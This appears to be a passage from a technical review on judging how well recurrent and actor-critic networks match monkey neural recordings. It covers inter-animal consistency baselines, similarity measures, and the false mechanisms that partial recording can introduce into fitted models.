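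Two brains differ even without noise, so inter-animal consistency usually lies below the noise ceiling. Suppose that, after correcting for noise, a second monkey predicts the first with a correlation of 0.6 and a network does so with 0.54. The network is far from the noise ceiling of 1, but it reaches 90 per cent of inter-animal consistency. Someone who knew only the noise ceiling might keep trying to improve the network by adding features specific to one monkey.

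Neural activity in some brain areas is very similar across monkeys. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour* (2023), Safaie, Chang and colleagues compared activity in the motor cortex of three monkeys that reached for one of eight targets. They reduced each recording to its ten strongest patterns of activity and aligned pairs of monkeys with canonical correlation analysis. The correlations between monkeys were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey. A decoder trained on one monkey also predicted a second monkey's hand movements almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey.

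Flexible alignment alone doesn't explain the high correlations in motor cortex, because they were much lower when Safaie and colleagues aligned randomly chosen stretches of behaviour. Neural activity was also more similar between different monkeys doing the same task than within a single monkey across two related tasks. But they expect less agreement in frontal cortex, where attention, motivation and strategy may differ between animals. Decision tasks depend on such areas, so the motor cortex figure can't serve as a baseline for those tasks.

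### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues' NeuroAI Turing Test uses inter-animal consistency as its passing threshold. Turing's original test requires a machine to produce behaviour that people can't distinguish from a human's. The NeuroAI version also requires the model's internal activity to match an animal's at least as closely as one animal's matches another's.

The researcher first chooses a measure of distance, D, which could come from regression, RSA or another method. Then there are two sets of distances to compute:

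Δ_organism = {D(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) for all pairs of different animals i and j}

Δ_model = {D(X_m, Xᵢ) for every animal i}

Here Xᵢ is the activity recorded from animal i and X_m is the model's activity. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger, for example in their median. Each choice of distance measure D gives a different test, and Feather and colleagues recommend using several.

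They also survey how close existing models come. The best models reach about 90 per cent of inter-animal consistency in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects, and nearly as much in the visual cortex of mice. Models also come close in the medial entorhinal cortex of rodents, an area involved in navigation, but there is a clear gap in human hearing.

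There is also a large gap between models and neural activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in timing that is closer to decision making than the visual areas are. In *Neural Foundations of Mental Simulation* (2023), Nayebi, Rajalingham and colleagues tested several kinds of network on predicting what happens next in a physical scene. The best were networks that predicted the scene's future in the internal code of a model already trained on video. Nayebi and colleagues describe the match to neural activity as reasonable, but according to Feather and colleagues, even the best networks in that study predict the activity far less accurately than recordings from another monkey do. The success in vision is therefore not evidence that recurrent networks match the areas where monkeys weigh evidence and rewards.

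### What a pass proves with few animals

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence of a match when there is little data, and many monkey experiments use two animals. With a symmetric measure, two monkeys give one distance between animals and two distances from the model to an animal. The worst possible result for the model is that both of its distances are larger than the one between animals. Under a rank test, which uses only the order of the distances, this result has a one in three chance of occurring by luck. The test therefore cannot reject any model at the usual 5 per cent level, even one made of random numbers.

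With three monkeys there are three distances of each kind, and the worst ordering has a probability of exactly 1 in 20, or 5 per cent, which still counts as failing to find a difference under the rule of Feather and colleagues. With four monkeys the probability falls to 1 in 210. Even these probabilities are too optimistic, because distances that involve the same animal are not independent. Similarly, the reaching study's 126 comparisons between recording sessions involve only three pairs of monkeys.

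The second condition still applies, so a random model should fail because its distances are larger. But with two monkeys, the test then depends on a single number, the distance between them. If they happen to be unusually different, a poor model can pass. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable gap in advance and require the data to rule out anything larger. A model would then fail if the data were inconclusive, and two monkeys would seldom provide enough data for it to pass.

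Small samples of neurons can also make the test too easy. Researchers can use every unit in a network to predict a monkey's neural activity, but when they predict it from a second monkey, they can use only the neurons they recorded. Suppose 50 neurons recorded in the second monkey predict the first monkey's activity with a correlation of 0.5, and a network does so with 0.45. The network seems to have reached 90 per cent of the monkey-to-monkey standard. If 500 neurons would have raised that standard to 0.8, the network would have reached only 56 per cent of it.

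Feather and colleagues accept that limited data can make the test lenient, and describe the measured consistency as a lower bound on the true consistency. They attribute this to the datasets rather than the test. To address it, they propose plotting how consistency grows with the number of neurons, stimuli and repetitions, then extrapolating. If consistency keeps rising, the experiment needs more data, but if it levels off, the remaining differences are probably real differences between individuals. Researchers can also pool the neurons of all animals but one and use the pool to predict the animal left out, although this helps only with more than two animals.

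They also point out that experiments can only rule models out, so a model that passes every available test has merely not been rejected yet. Passing the tests therefore gives little assurance that the network can be used in place of unrecorded neurons.

### Choosing the mapping from the animals themselves

Whether two systems' representations appear to match depends on how flexible a mapping the measure allows between them. Pairing single units with single neurons is so strict that two real brains may fail to match, while a flexible enough mapping could make almost any two systems look alike. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose using comparisons between animals to set the flexibility. Their inter-animal transform class is the strictest set of mappings that still translates one animal's activity into another's as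 accurately as possible. They would require a model to match a brain under those same mappings, in both directions.

In principle, an algorithm could learn this class directly from many pairs of animals. Thobani and colleagues did not have enough data for that, so they tried out a handful of existing and new mappings. They judged each one by two criteria. It should predict activity in one subject from the same brain area in another, and it should keep different areas apart. For the second criterion they used the silhouette score:

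s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between an area's activity in one subject and the same area's activity in other subjects, and b is its average dissimilarity to other areas. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. If an area is no more similar to its counterparts in other subjects than to other areas, the score is 0.

Thobani and colleagues began with artificial "subjects", which were copies of one image-processing network trained from different random starting weights. Linear regression predicted one copy's responses from another's only moderately well, because each unit passes its summed inputs through a nonlinear activation function. The summed inputs in one copy were almost a linear function of those in another, but the outputs were not. At the next layer, the summed inputs were again almost linearly related. They call this alternating pattern zippering,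 and built a mapping that inverts the activation function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the activation function.

The new mapping predicted the copies better than linear regression did, and nearly as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million examples. It also separated the layers better than either. Soft matching, which pairs individual units but allows for populations of different sizes, did worse on both criteria and was too strict to identify the same layer in two copies.

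An approximate version of the zippering map again predicted other animals' neural responses better than linear regression did, this time in recordings from six brain areas of 31 mice that watched 118 visual stimuli. Soft matching again came last. In human brain scans, ridge regression did best, perhaps because a scan averages over too many neurons to show the bend. Thobani and colleagues conclude that a mapping can be both accurate and specific, contrary to the common worry that researchers have to trade one for the other.

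Mapping in both directions also helped to tell models apart. Regression from the networks to human brain scans hardly distinguished ordinary vision networks from topographic ones, which have an additional incentive to arrange their units across a surface somewhat as the cortex does. Regression from the scans to the networks separated the two and favoured the topographic networks, which earlier evidence had also supported. As monkey C in the made-up example shows, a network can predict everything in a brain and still contain signals that the brain lacks, and only regression from the brain to the network exposes them.

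Predicting a network's units from recorded monkey neurons, the reverse direction, has a problem that Thobani and colleagues acknowledge. If the neurons fail to predict a unit, the brain may lack that signal, or the electrodes may have missed it. The evidence about mechanisms is also narrower than the evidence about brain areas. It mainly concerns the nonlinearity in each unit's response, which the team knew in the artificial networks but could only infer in mice. They did not test monkeys or decision tasks.

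### Could the scores identify a known network?

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested the measures on a problem with a known answer. They replaced the brain with an artificial vision network and checked whether they could use the scores to identify the right architecture from six candidates. These included standard convolutional networks, a recurrent network called CORnet-S and a transformer. The correct candidate usually had the same architecture as the network that replaced the brain, but different starting weights.

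They made the problem easier than the real one. The data had no noise, the correct answer was always among the candidates, and they sampled 3,000 units from each target layer. They estimated that matching the coverage of real recordings would mean sampling between 1 and 200 units.

With regression, the right architecture usually scored highest, but for several layers in three of the networks a wrong one did. For some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrence, the recurrent CORnet-S scored highest. A researcher studying a brain this way would have wrongly concluded that it used feedback. With CKA, the right network always scored highest, although sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when Han and colleagues used all the target's units.

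The choice of images also mattered. Photographs and realistic synthetic objects separated the candidates better than textures and noise did, even in early layers. This suggests that the random-dot task may not separate the candidates well, because its stimuli are closer to noise than to photographs.

In a harder version of the test, Han and colleagues tried to identify only the general type of network. They compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, none of which was among the candidates. In many layers, the two types' scores did not differ significantly. With CKA, this happened in 7 layers of ResNet34, a convolutional network, and in 7 layers of a transformer. The scores often depended more on which example of a type they chose than on the type itself.

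A bigger problem for linear regression is that AlexNet, a convolutional network, predicted neurons in the monkey's visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet with different starting weights. If an identical architecture can't do better, we may be unable to interpret a higher score as a sign of a better architecture. The zippering result may explain part of this, since linear regression understates how similar two copies of a network are. A better mapping could raise the score between copies and make it easier to tell the right architecture from the wrong ones.

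Han and colleagues also give reasons for optimism. The measures identified most targets, and identification improved in deeper layers and with more units. They recommend natural images, larger recordings and stimuli designed to make rival architectures respond differently. They also recommend checking the architecture separately, with anatomy and other standard tools. Two different architectures may carry out the same computation, in which case confusing them does little harm to claims about what information the neurons carry, though it still matters for claims about how the neurons are connected.

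### Equal scores, different circuits

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, deliberately changed a network's internal organisation and tested whether the standard scores would detect the change. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. In the ordinary networks, most units responded to several digits. In the others, an additional training term pushed units that preferred the same digit to respond alike, which made each unit more specialised. Both kinds of network were right about 98.5 per cent of the time.

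They trained 20 networks of each kind and compared both kinds with the ordinary ones.

| | Ordinary networks | Specialist networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in how units are organised | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Overlap between the units used for different digits, last hidden layer | 0.463 | 0.407 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

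RSA and CKA did not distinguish ordinary networks from specialist ones. Bertram and colleagues propose the measure in the third row instead. It treats each unit as a point positioned by its responses to all the stimuli, then compares the shapes of the two networks' clouds of points. The units form a continuum in an ordinary network and clusters in a specialist one.

The specialist networks also used more separate sets of units for different digits, and in one layer, units that preferred the same digit had much stronger ties to one another. But the overlap between digits fell by only about an eighth, and the difference on blurred images was only just significant. The experiment shows that networks with equal scores can work very differently inside, though not that they usually do. A high score alone is therefore not enough to infer a shared circuit. Monkey A is a smaller example, since mixed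 neurons got the same scores as specialised units.

Most similarity measures also missed differences in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. Bertram and colleagues picked small groups of neurons that either covered the whole range of response types or came from a few tight clusters. Both kinds of group scored close to the maximum for similarity to the full population on nearly every measure. The exception was a classifier that identified the stimulus from the most similar responses. In one dataset, its accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons came from clusters. A measure that requires definite answers may therefore detect differences that a correlation misses.

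Feather and colleagues recommend also using measures that compare single units, and list soft matching as a way to find out whether units have the same tuning. But such measures can underestimate how similar two networks are when both represent the same features. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of tiny networks to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. With more features than units, each unit has to represent several, an arrangement known as superposition. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights grouped the features differently, and few of their units matched well.

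To undo the grouping, Longon and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. This second network rewrites the first one's activity as a larger set of units, few of which are active at once, so that each can stand for one feature. After this rewriting, soft matching was much higher between networks with 16 and 32 units but lower between those with 8, perhaps because networks that small had few features in common. Regression from a network to human brain scans also improved when they used the rewritten activity.

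These two findings support opposite conclusions because they concern different questions. If a researcher wants to know which variables the unrecorded neurons carry as a population, it doesn't matter much how those variables are spread over units, and penalizing different groupings is misleading. But the grouping is essential for predicting the tuning of a single unrecorded neuron or the effect of silencing one group of cells. Bertram and colleagues say that their results limit what RSA and CKA can support but don't make them useless. They also don't claim that their own measure identifies causal circuits, which requires intervening on the network and the brain.

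### Actor-critic networks and the missing second monkey

None of the comparisons between actor-critic networks and monkeys described earlier uses an inter-animal baseline. Most of these studies had no recordings to compute one from. Márton and colleagues had recordings from two monkeys, but they pooled the neurons and used untrained networks as their baseline. Their trained networks' correlation of 0.71 with the prefrontal cortex is therefore hard to judge, because one monkey's neurons might predict the other's with a correlation of 0.72 or 0.95.

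The closest example of a more systematic comparison uses recurrent networks trained by supervised learning. In *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* (Rajalingham, Sohn and Jazayeri, 2025), monkeys played a version of Pong in which the ball disappeared behind a screen before they had to intercept it. The team recorded 1,552 neurons in one monkey and 337 in another. They trained 192 networks on the game without using the neural data. Some were trained only to intercept the ball, while others were also trained to output its position, in some cases even while it was hidden.

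The team then used a noise-corrected form of RSA, which correlated the distances between states in each network with those in the frontal cortex. Networks that had to keep track of the hidden ball matched the neurons better. Across all the networks, tracking accuracy accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in these similarity scores, while performance in the game accounted for only 24 per cent. The ranking therefore supports the hypothesis that the monkeys' brains track the ball while it is out of sight.

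From about a quarter of a second after the ball started to move, Rajalingham and colleagues could read from the monkeys' neurons where it would end up. But in even the best networks, this information built up only gradually. The main results compare the networks with one another rather than with a second monkey, so a network can clearly rank first and still match the neurons poorly.

An actor-critic study could add the second monkey, but this is harder in tasks that involve learning from reward. In the reversal task, a neuron's activity on a given trial depends on the outcomes of earlier trials, and no two monkeys get the same sequence of outcomes. Researchers can feed a network the exact sequence that one monkey experienced but can't do this with another monkey, so the comparison would favor the network. Safaie and colleagues faced a similar problem with monkeys that reached for random targets.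 They selected movements that happened to be alike, which gave them up to 29 shared conditions. For reversal learning, researchers could match trials by the last few choices and rewards, and compare the network with each monkey on the matched trials.

They would also need to report an untrained network's score and run the mapping in both directions. With only two monkeys, such a study could estimate how far the network falls short of a second animal, but could not establish that the network is indistinguishable from one.

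## What unrecorded neurons can hide

When an electrode array misses most of a circuit, the unrecorded neurons still affect the recording because they send signals to the recorded ones. If researchers fit a model to the recorded neurons alone, the model usually accounts for this influence with connections among those neurons that don't exist in the circuit.

The problem most directly affects data-constrained networks, such as the models Kim and colleagues recommended for the prefrontal cortex, because researchers fit these networks to the recordings.

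### A chain that looks like a loop

As a made-up example, take ten units in a row. Each has a time constant τ of 100 milliseconds and excites only the next unit in the row:

τ dz₁/dt = −z₁

τ dzₖ/dt = −zₖ + zₖ₋₁  (for k = 2 to 10)

At time 0 a brief pulse sets unit 1's activity to 1. This activity soon fades, but in the meantime it drives unit 2, which drives unit 3, and so on. The summed activity of all ten units is still 0.97 after half a second, 0.46 after one second and 0.07 after a second and a half, so the chain retains a trace of the pulse for about a second.

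Suppose that an experimenter can record only the sum, and fits the simplest possible model to it, a single unit with the same time constant and a connection of strength w to itself:

τ dx/dt = −x + wx

This unit decays with a time constant of τ / (1 − w). If w is 0, almost nothing remains after one second, so the model needs a large w to reproduce the long memory. A w of 0.939 best predicts each point of the sum from the point 10 milliseconds earlier, which gives a time constant of about 1.6 seconds. Each prediction is off by less than 1 per cent of the pulse's height. Despite this close fit, the model has the wrong mechanism, because no unit in the chain excites itself.

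A careful experimenter could catch the mistake in this case by letting the fitted unit run freely from the start. The unit fades steadily, to 0.74 after half a second and 0.40 after a second and a half, while the real sum stays nearly flat and then drops. But this test requires a single clean pulse. When input is continuous and the recording is noisy, the responses to many pulses overlap and the difference is much harder to see.

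### Two circuits, one diagnosis

In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied this problem by simulating a "teacher" network whose wiring they knew, recording some of its units, and fitting a "student" network to the recording. They could then compare the student's mechanism with the teacher's. The teacher was easier to model than a real brain because its input was either known exactly or pure noise, and in most tests the student's units followed the same equation as the teacher's.

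They began with two teacher networks of 500 units that each kept a running total of an input signal. One was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity sustains itself almost perfectly and its strength stores the total. The other was a chain like the one above, but each link was a pattern spread over all 500 units, so looking at units one at a time could not have revealed the chain.

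From each teacher they recorded 25 units, or 5 per cent, and fitted a linear model with five internal variables. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor. Qian and colleagues measured this with a score from earlier work:

line attractor score = log₂(τ₁ / τ₂)

Here τ₁ is the slowest timescale in the fitted model and τ₂ the second slowest. Nair and colleagues counted a score above 1 as evidence of a line attractor when they reported one for aggression in the hypothalamus. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. That was right for the first teacher, although the fit underestimated how slow the pattern was. It was wrong for the chain, because no pattern there sustains itself.

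An experimenter who fits such a model and finds a line attractor has learned almost nothing about which of the two circuits produced the data, because the finding is about equally likely under either circuit (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

### Where the missing drive goes

For linear networks driven by noise, Qian and colleagues worked out exactly which weights the student ends up with after a very long recording. If R stands for the recorded units and H for the hidden ones, their result can be written as

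fitted weights = B_RR + B_RH (S_HR S_RR⁻¹)

B_RR holds the true weights among the recorded units, and B_RH holds the true weights from hidden units to recorded ones. S holds the covariances of the units' activity, so the bracket is the best linear prediction of the hidden activity from the recorded activity. The second term is the error, which disappears if the hidden units don't drive the recorded ones or if the two groups' activity is uncorrelated. Recording for longer doesn't remove it, because the formula already assumes unlimited recording time.

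If an experimenter records only the last few units of a very long chain, the fit gets the connections between those units right but wrongly replaces everything upstream with a connection from the first recorded unit to itself. As the hidden part of the chain grows, the strength of this false connection approaches 1, which would make the unit a perfect memory. Qian and colleagues call it a "spurious autapse" in their conference slides (an autapse is a neuron's connection to itself).

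Recovery succeeds when the teacher's connectivity is normal, meaning that the network's activity breaks down into separate patterns, each of which affects only itself. Symmetric networks, in which every connection has an equal one in the opposite direction, are one example. Qian and colleagues prove that for a normal teacher, in the limit of a long recording and a negligible penalty on large weights, the student's slowest timescale is never longer than the teacher's.

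They also prove that a line attractor in a symmetric network survives heavy undersampling. Suppose that the pattern sustains itself with strength 1 − ε, where 1 would be perfect. If d of the D units are recorded, the fitted strength falls short of the true one by an amount of order

ε D / d

Their bound puts the fitted strength at about 0.97 or higher when ε = 0.001, 25 of 500 units are recorded, and all other patterns have a strength of 0.2. The true pattern lasts 1,000 times a single unit's time constant, and the fitted one might last only 32 times that constant. But no other fitted pattern lasts more than 1.25 times the constant, so the line attractor still stands out.

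Recording a few neurons is therefore enough for some circuits. But whether a circuit is normal depends on all its wiring, including the unrecorded part. Symmetry in particular is unlikely in cortex, where an excitatory neuron can drive an inhibitory one that suppresses it in return.

### More false attractors

Qian and colleagues also found this error with "low-rank" teachers, whose connections act through only two or three patterns of activity. None of these patterns sustained itself. Yet students fitted to 5 per cent of the units showed a false line attractor when the teacher had two patterns, and a false plane of near-resting states when it had three. In both cases the student matched the recorded activity almost perfectly.

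Linear networks can't learn self-excitation stronger than 1, because their activity would grow without limit. When Qian and colleagues gave the units a response that levels off, this constraint no longer applied, and the student networks learned false resting points and false limit cycles (oscillations that never die out). Four fitting methods all produced the wrong kind of dynamics when the team recorded 5 or 10 per cent of the units.

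The error remained even when Qian and colleagues added 200 hidden units to a student fitted to 10 per cent of its teacher's units. Hidden units can improve a fit, but a better fit does not show that the connections are right. In *Data-driven inference of hidden nodes in networks* (2019), a model of 80 neurons in the salamander retina explained their activity best with four hidden units. Four was the number that the data could support after a penalty for complexity, so it is not an estimate of how many cells the electrodes missed.

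Researchers' preference for simple models makes the problem worse. They commonly choose the smallest number of internal variables that explains most of the recorded activity. For both 500-unit integrators, this rule would select at most two variables, which are too few to form a long chain and so can produce a long memory only by sustaining themselves.

### A simulated zebrafish

A model can predict neural activity well and still have the wrong mechanism, even when researchers record every unit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) used a simulated zebrafish larva that swims and turns to follow moving stripes. The researchers recorded all 36 units in the part of its circuit they wanted to model, under four patterns of visual motion. A language model then wrote and repeatedly improved programs to predict the activity under three of the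 patterns, and the researchers kept the fourth for a final test.

The best program from an unrestricted search beat standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on the familiar patterns, but did badly on the new one. In the real circuit, a group of units called the late pretectum responds to input from the early pretectum and has no internal feedback. The program made little use of that input and relied instead on feedback within the late pretectum, just as the model fitted to the chain had replaced outside input with internal memory.

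In another search, Lueckmann and colleagues specified which connections existed, but not their strengths or signs (excitatory or inhibitory). The best program from this search recovered the signs and relative strengths, and its error in effective connectivity was more than 30 times smaller. It also predicted the new pattern far better. The 50 best programs from each search differed in the same way.

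But the wiring information included the fact that the late pretectum has no feedback, which ruled out the exact mistake the unrestricted search had made. Researchers have no comparable wiring diagram for the neurons they record in a monkey's prefrontal cortex. Lueckmann and colleagues also left partial recording for later work, so their result doesn't show that a wiring diagram would compensate for missing neurons.

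Their test of missing input is closer to the monkey experiments. They took the true circuit, with every connection correct, and removed the signal from the eyes. Its predictions of the activity were then worse than a crude guess that activity stays at its recent average. Without the input, the circuit's activity decays to rest, while in the fish the moving stripes keep it going. Researchers who ranked models by prediction error would have rejected the right one. Any recorded area of a monkey's cortex also receives signals from areas that the electrodes miss, so a correct model of that area could be rejected for the same reason.

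### Hidden variables without their dynamics

Models sometimes recover variables they were never shown. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) tested this on the standard equations for a nerve impulse, which Hodgkin and Huxley published in 1952. An experimenter can measure the current and the voltage across the membrane. The equations also contain three hidden variables, n, m and h, which describe how far the cell's potassium and sodium channels are open.

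Zang and colleagues trained networks to predict simulated currents and voltages without access to the hidden variables. They then fitted a decoder to estimate these variables from a network's internal state and the voltage. In tests where the experimenter controls the voltage, the decoder recovered the fastest hidden variable, m, with an R² of 0.992 in a network with three internal variables.

They then checked whether m changed at the right rate when the network's own dynamics moved it. The R² for the rate was only 0.271 on the same data points. Networks with six internal variables did slightly better at recovering m (0.994) and worse on its rate (0.109). The true equations, rewritten in other coordinates, scored 0.995 and 0.970 on the same test, so the test can detect the right dynamics.

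This happens partly because m changes quickly. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, an error e in m becomes an error of e / τ_m in its rate of change, where τ_m is the time constant of m. If τ_m is 0.2 milliseconds, an error of 0.01 in m makes the rate wrong by 0.05 per millisecond. The decoder adds its own errors, which can cancel this one or increase it. The high score for m is also less impressive than it looks, because the voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976.

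Zang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the networks and decoders they tested. Still, their result suggests that even when researchers can decode the same running total of evidence from a network and a monkey's neurons, the two systems may update that total by different rules.

### How error depends on the number of neurons

Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, analysed how many neurons researchers would need to record to reconstruct slow dynamics. They used a simple model in which a large network holds one variable with two stable states, and calculated the error in the rate at which that variable leaves the midpoint between them. As long as the recorded neurons are a small part of the network,

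error ∝ T / √N

where T is the timescale of the variable and N the number of recorded neurons. Halving the error takes four times as many neurons. Reconstructing a process that lasts a second as accurately as one that lasts a tenth of a second takes 100 times as many. Once the recording covers most of the network, the error falls faster than this.

The formula compares errors without giving their sizes, and a real decision involves more than one variable. But the formula does explain why a recording can be large enough for one purpose and too small for another. Dinc and colleagues conclude that thousands of neurons may be enough to read out what a population represents at a given moment, while predicting how its activity will develop over seconds may take millions. Reversal learning is one of the slow processes because it spans several trials.

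### Does a task-trained network escape?

Researchers train an actor-critic network on rewards, without the recordings, so missing neurons can't distort its weights. It also has no unrecorded units or unknown inputs, so if its units pass activity along a chain, a researcher can see the chain. These are advantages over a data-constrained network, and probably the best argument for using task-trained networks where recordings are sparse.

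But the recordings are the only check on whether the monkey's brain works in the same way, and a small sample is a weak check. It can miss the one difference that matters, as with the parity network, where two versions differed only in a unit that wasn't measured. It can also make a good match look poor. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes a test in which two sets of electrodes recorded the same brain region in the same animal. Their CKA similarity should average 1, but the usual estimates were far lower and depended strongly on the number of neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) explain this underestimate mathematically in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* and offer a way to correct it.

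Even after correction for both neurons and stimuli, scores between different animals were only about 0.6 in the first visual area and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex. Some of the shortfall therefore reflects real differences between animals, which a researcher couldn't distinguish from the effect of too few electrodes without the correction.

Task-trained networks have their own bias, which can favor the same result as the bias from partial recording. The 40 ordinary networks that Qian and Pehlevan trained to add up evidence all stored the total along a line of resting states, called a line attractor. A small model fitted to a few neurons tends to contain such a line whether or not the brain does. So if a researcher finds a line attractor in both a task-trained network and a model fitted to the monkey's neurons, the match may look like independent confirmation even though the methods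 produced both results.

Before comparing a task-trained network with the monkey, a researcher can hide most of its units, analyse the rest as if electrodes had recorded them, and check whether the analysis finds the network's actual mechanism. A brain doesn't allow this check. Repeating it with a rival network that solves the same task differently would show whether a sample of that size can tell the two apart. If it can't, a similar recording from the monkey couldn't either. Passing the check would not guarantee that the analysis works on the monkey, because hiding 95 per cent of a network with a few hundred units leaves out much less than electrodes miss in a monkey's cortex.

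### Larger samples, changing samples and perturbations

Larger recordings help most when they cover a substantial part of the circuit that does the computation. In Dinc and colleagues' model, recording about 2,800 neurons instead of 706, the median in the reversal experiment, would halve the error. But in a circuit of many millions of neurons, nearly all the hidden drive would remain.

Researchers can also record a changing subset of neurons, so that those hidden at one moment are visible at another. *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) proposes this method. In a simulated network of 50 neurons, it recovered the connections reasonably well with only five neurons observed at each step. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019) reports that recording more subsets improves the reconstruction, especially when each subset is small.

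The method depends on recording both neurons in a pair at the same time. When five of 50 neurons are recorded at each step, any given pair is recorded together in about 0.8 per cent of the steps. With 706 of the 1.7 billion neurons in a monkey's cortex, chosen at random, the figure would be about 2 in 10 trillion. Changing the sample can therefore help with a small local circuit but not with the whole cortex. It also works better with microscopes than with electrodes, because a laser can move quickly from one group of cells to another.

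Perturbing the neurons adds information that passive recording may never provide. In the ten-unit chain, the response to a pulse in unit 1 lasts about a second, while the response to the same pulse in unit 10 fades with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. The fitted model has only one unit, so every pulse fades equally slowly. An experimenter could find this mistake by stimulating at two places and recording only the sum.

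*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) supports this with a proof that data from stimulation can determine hidden dynamics up to an affine map (a linear change of coordinates plus a shift). The proof makes assumptions about the noise and how the hidden state shapes the recording. It also covers experiments where researchers must discard the channels they are stimulating, as with electrodes in human patients, provided the data include periods without stimulation.

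Qian and colleagues point to work by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues, who used light to disturb neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys. Models restricted to low-rank connections captured the activity's rapid return to a few shared patterns, while models fitted with unrestricted weights did not readily predict how the activity would respond. Nobody yet knows how precisely an experimenter would have to target the neurons to tell a line attractor from a chain spread over a whole population.

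## Testing whether the mechanism is the same

A network and a monkey have a mechanistic match if the same causal process produces their behaviour. Recordings alone can't establish this, because a cause is something that changes the result when you change it, so a match in mechanism has to survive interventions. Suppose that a researcher disturbs the network in some way, I, and disturbs the monkey's brain in the corresponding way, I′. For that disturbance, the mechanisms match if

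P_network(a, t | s, do(I)) = P_monkey(a, t | s, do(I′))

If the mechanism is the same, the disturbed network and the disturbed monkey should be equally likely to give response a at time t to stimulus s. One such match is weak evidence, because two different mechanisms can react alike to one disturbance and differently to the next. The researcher also needs a way to decide which disturbance of the network corresponds to which disturbance of the brain.

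Researchers who compare trained networks with monkeys have usually disturbed the neurons only in the network, so they also use two less direct tests. They can vary the training to see whether the network still resembles the brain, or train many copies of a network to see which parts of the mechanism recur.

### Reward or correct answers

Codol, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks to move a simulated primate arm, some by supervised learning and others from reward. They compared the networks with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys that made the same movements. Only the reward-trained networks matched the neurons in how their activity was arranged and how it changed over time. The match also depended on the simulated limb having realistic mechanics.

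Monkeys and reward-trained networks both adapted quickly when their movements were disturbed, while supervised networks did not adapt in the same way. This evidence comes from intervening on animals as well as networks, although the intervention did not directly manipulate neurons.

The reward-trained networks operated at what physicists call the edge of chaos. If a small disturbance shifts a network's activity by a distance d(0), the distance after a time t is roughly

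d(t) ≈ d(0) × exp(λt)

When λ is negative, the disturbance dies out. At −5 per second, less than 1 per cent of it remains after one second. When λ is positive, the disturbance grows and the activity becomes chaotic. At the edge of chaos, λ is close to 0, so a disturbance lasts for a long time without growing. Codol and colleagues found this by analysing the networks, and it is still an inference that the monkeys' motor cortex works the same way.

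Their result supports using actor-critic networks, but it is a problem for much of the evidence so far, since Márton, Kim and Rajalingham and their colleagues all used supervised training. Those supervised networks still reproduced several features of frontal neurons, so some kinds of match don't require reward. The match can also depend on more than the learning signal. Bu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, found that pretraining a network that controls an arm brought its activity closer to that of the cortex.

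When a monkey reaches, the activity of its motor cortex rotates through the space of firing rates. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) reports that networks controlling a model arm show such rotations even without recurrent connections. The signals coming back from the limb rotate too, as does activity in the monkeys' somatosensory cortex, which receives sensation from the body. Rotation is therefore poor evidence that recurrent connections within motor cortex generate the movement. The gradual build-up of evidence in Wispinski and colleagues' agents is a better sign of recurrence, because it disappeared when the agents lost their feedback connections.

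In *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning*, Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on reward with networks trained on correct answers. Each network performed a decision task in which it received two noisy signals and a cue indicating which one to judge. The reward-trained networks learned by proximal policy optimisation, the actor-critic method that Wispinski and colleagues used. Both kinds of network could become very accurate.

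To find out how the networks represented the signals, Kononov and colleagues held the input constant and watched where the activity settled. In supervised networks, it nearly always settled at a fixed point. In reward-trained networks, especially when the evidence was weak, it often settled into a quasi-periodic oscillation, a rhythm that never exactly repeats. These networks still used two fixed points to hold the final decision. A wider spread of starting weights made the oscillations much more common after reward training but had a negligible effect after supervised training.

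The reward-trained and supervised networks also differed in how their units were organised. In the reward-trained networks, one group of units responded to positive evidence and another, about equally large, responded to negative evidence. Units excited others in their own group and inhibited those in the opposing group. These networks' accuracy rose above chance when the groups and the two decision states appeared during training. Supervised networks usually had groups of very unequal size.

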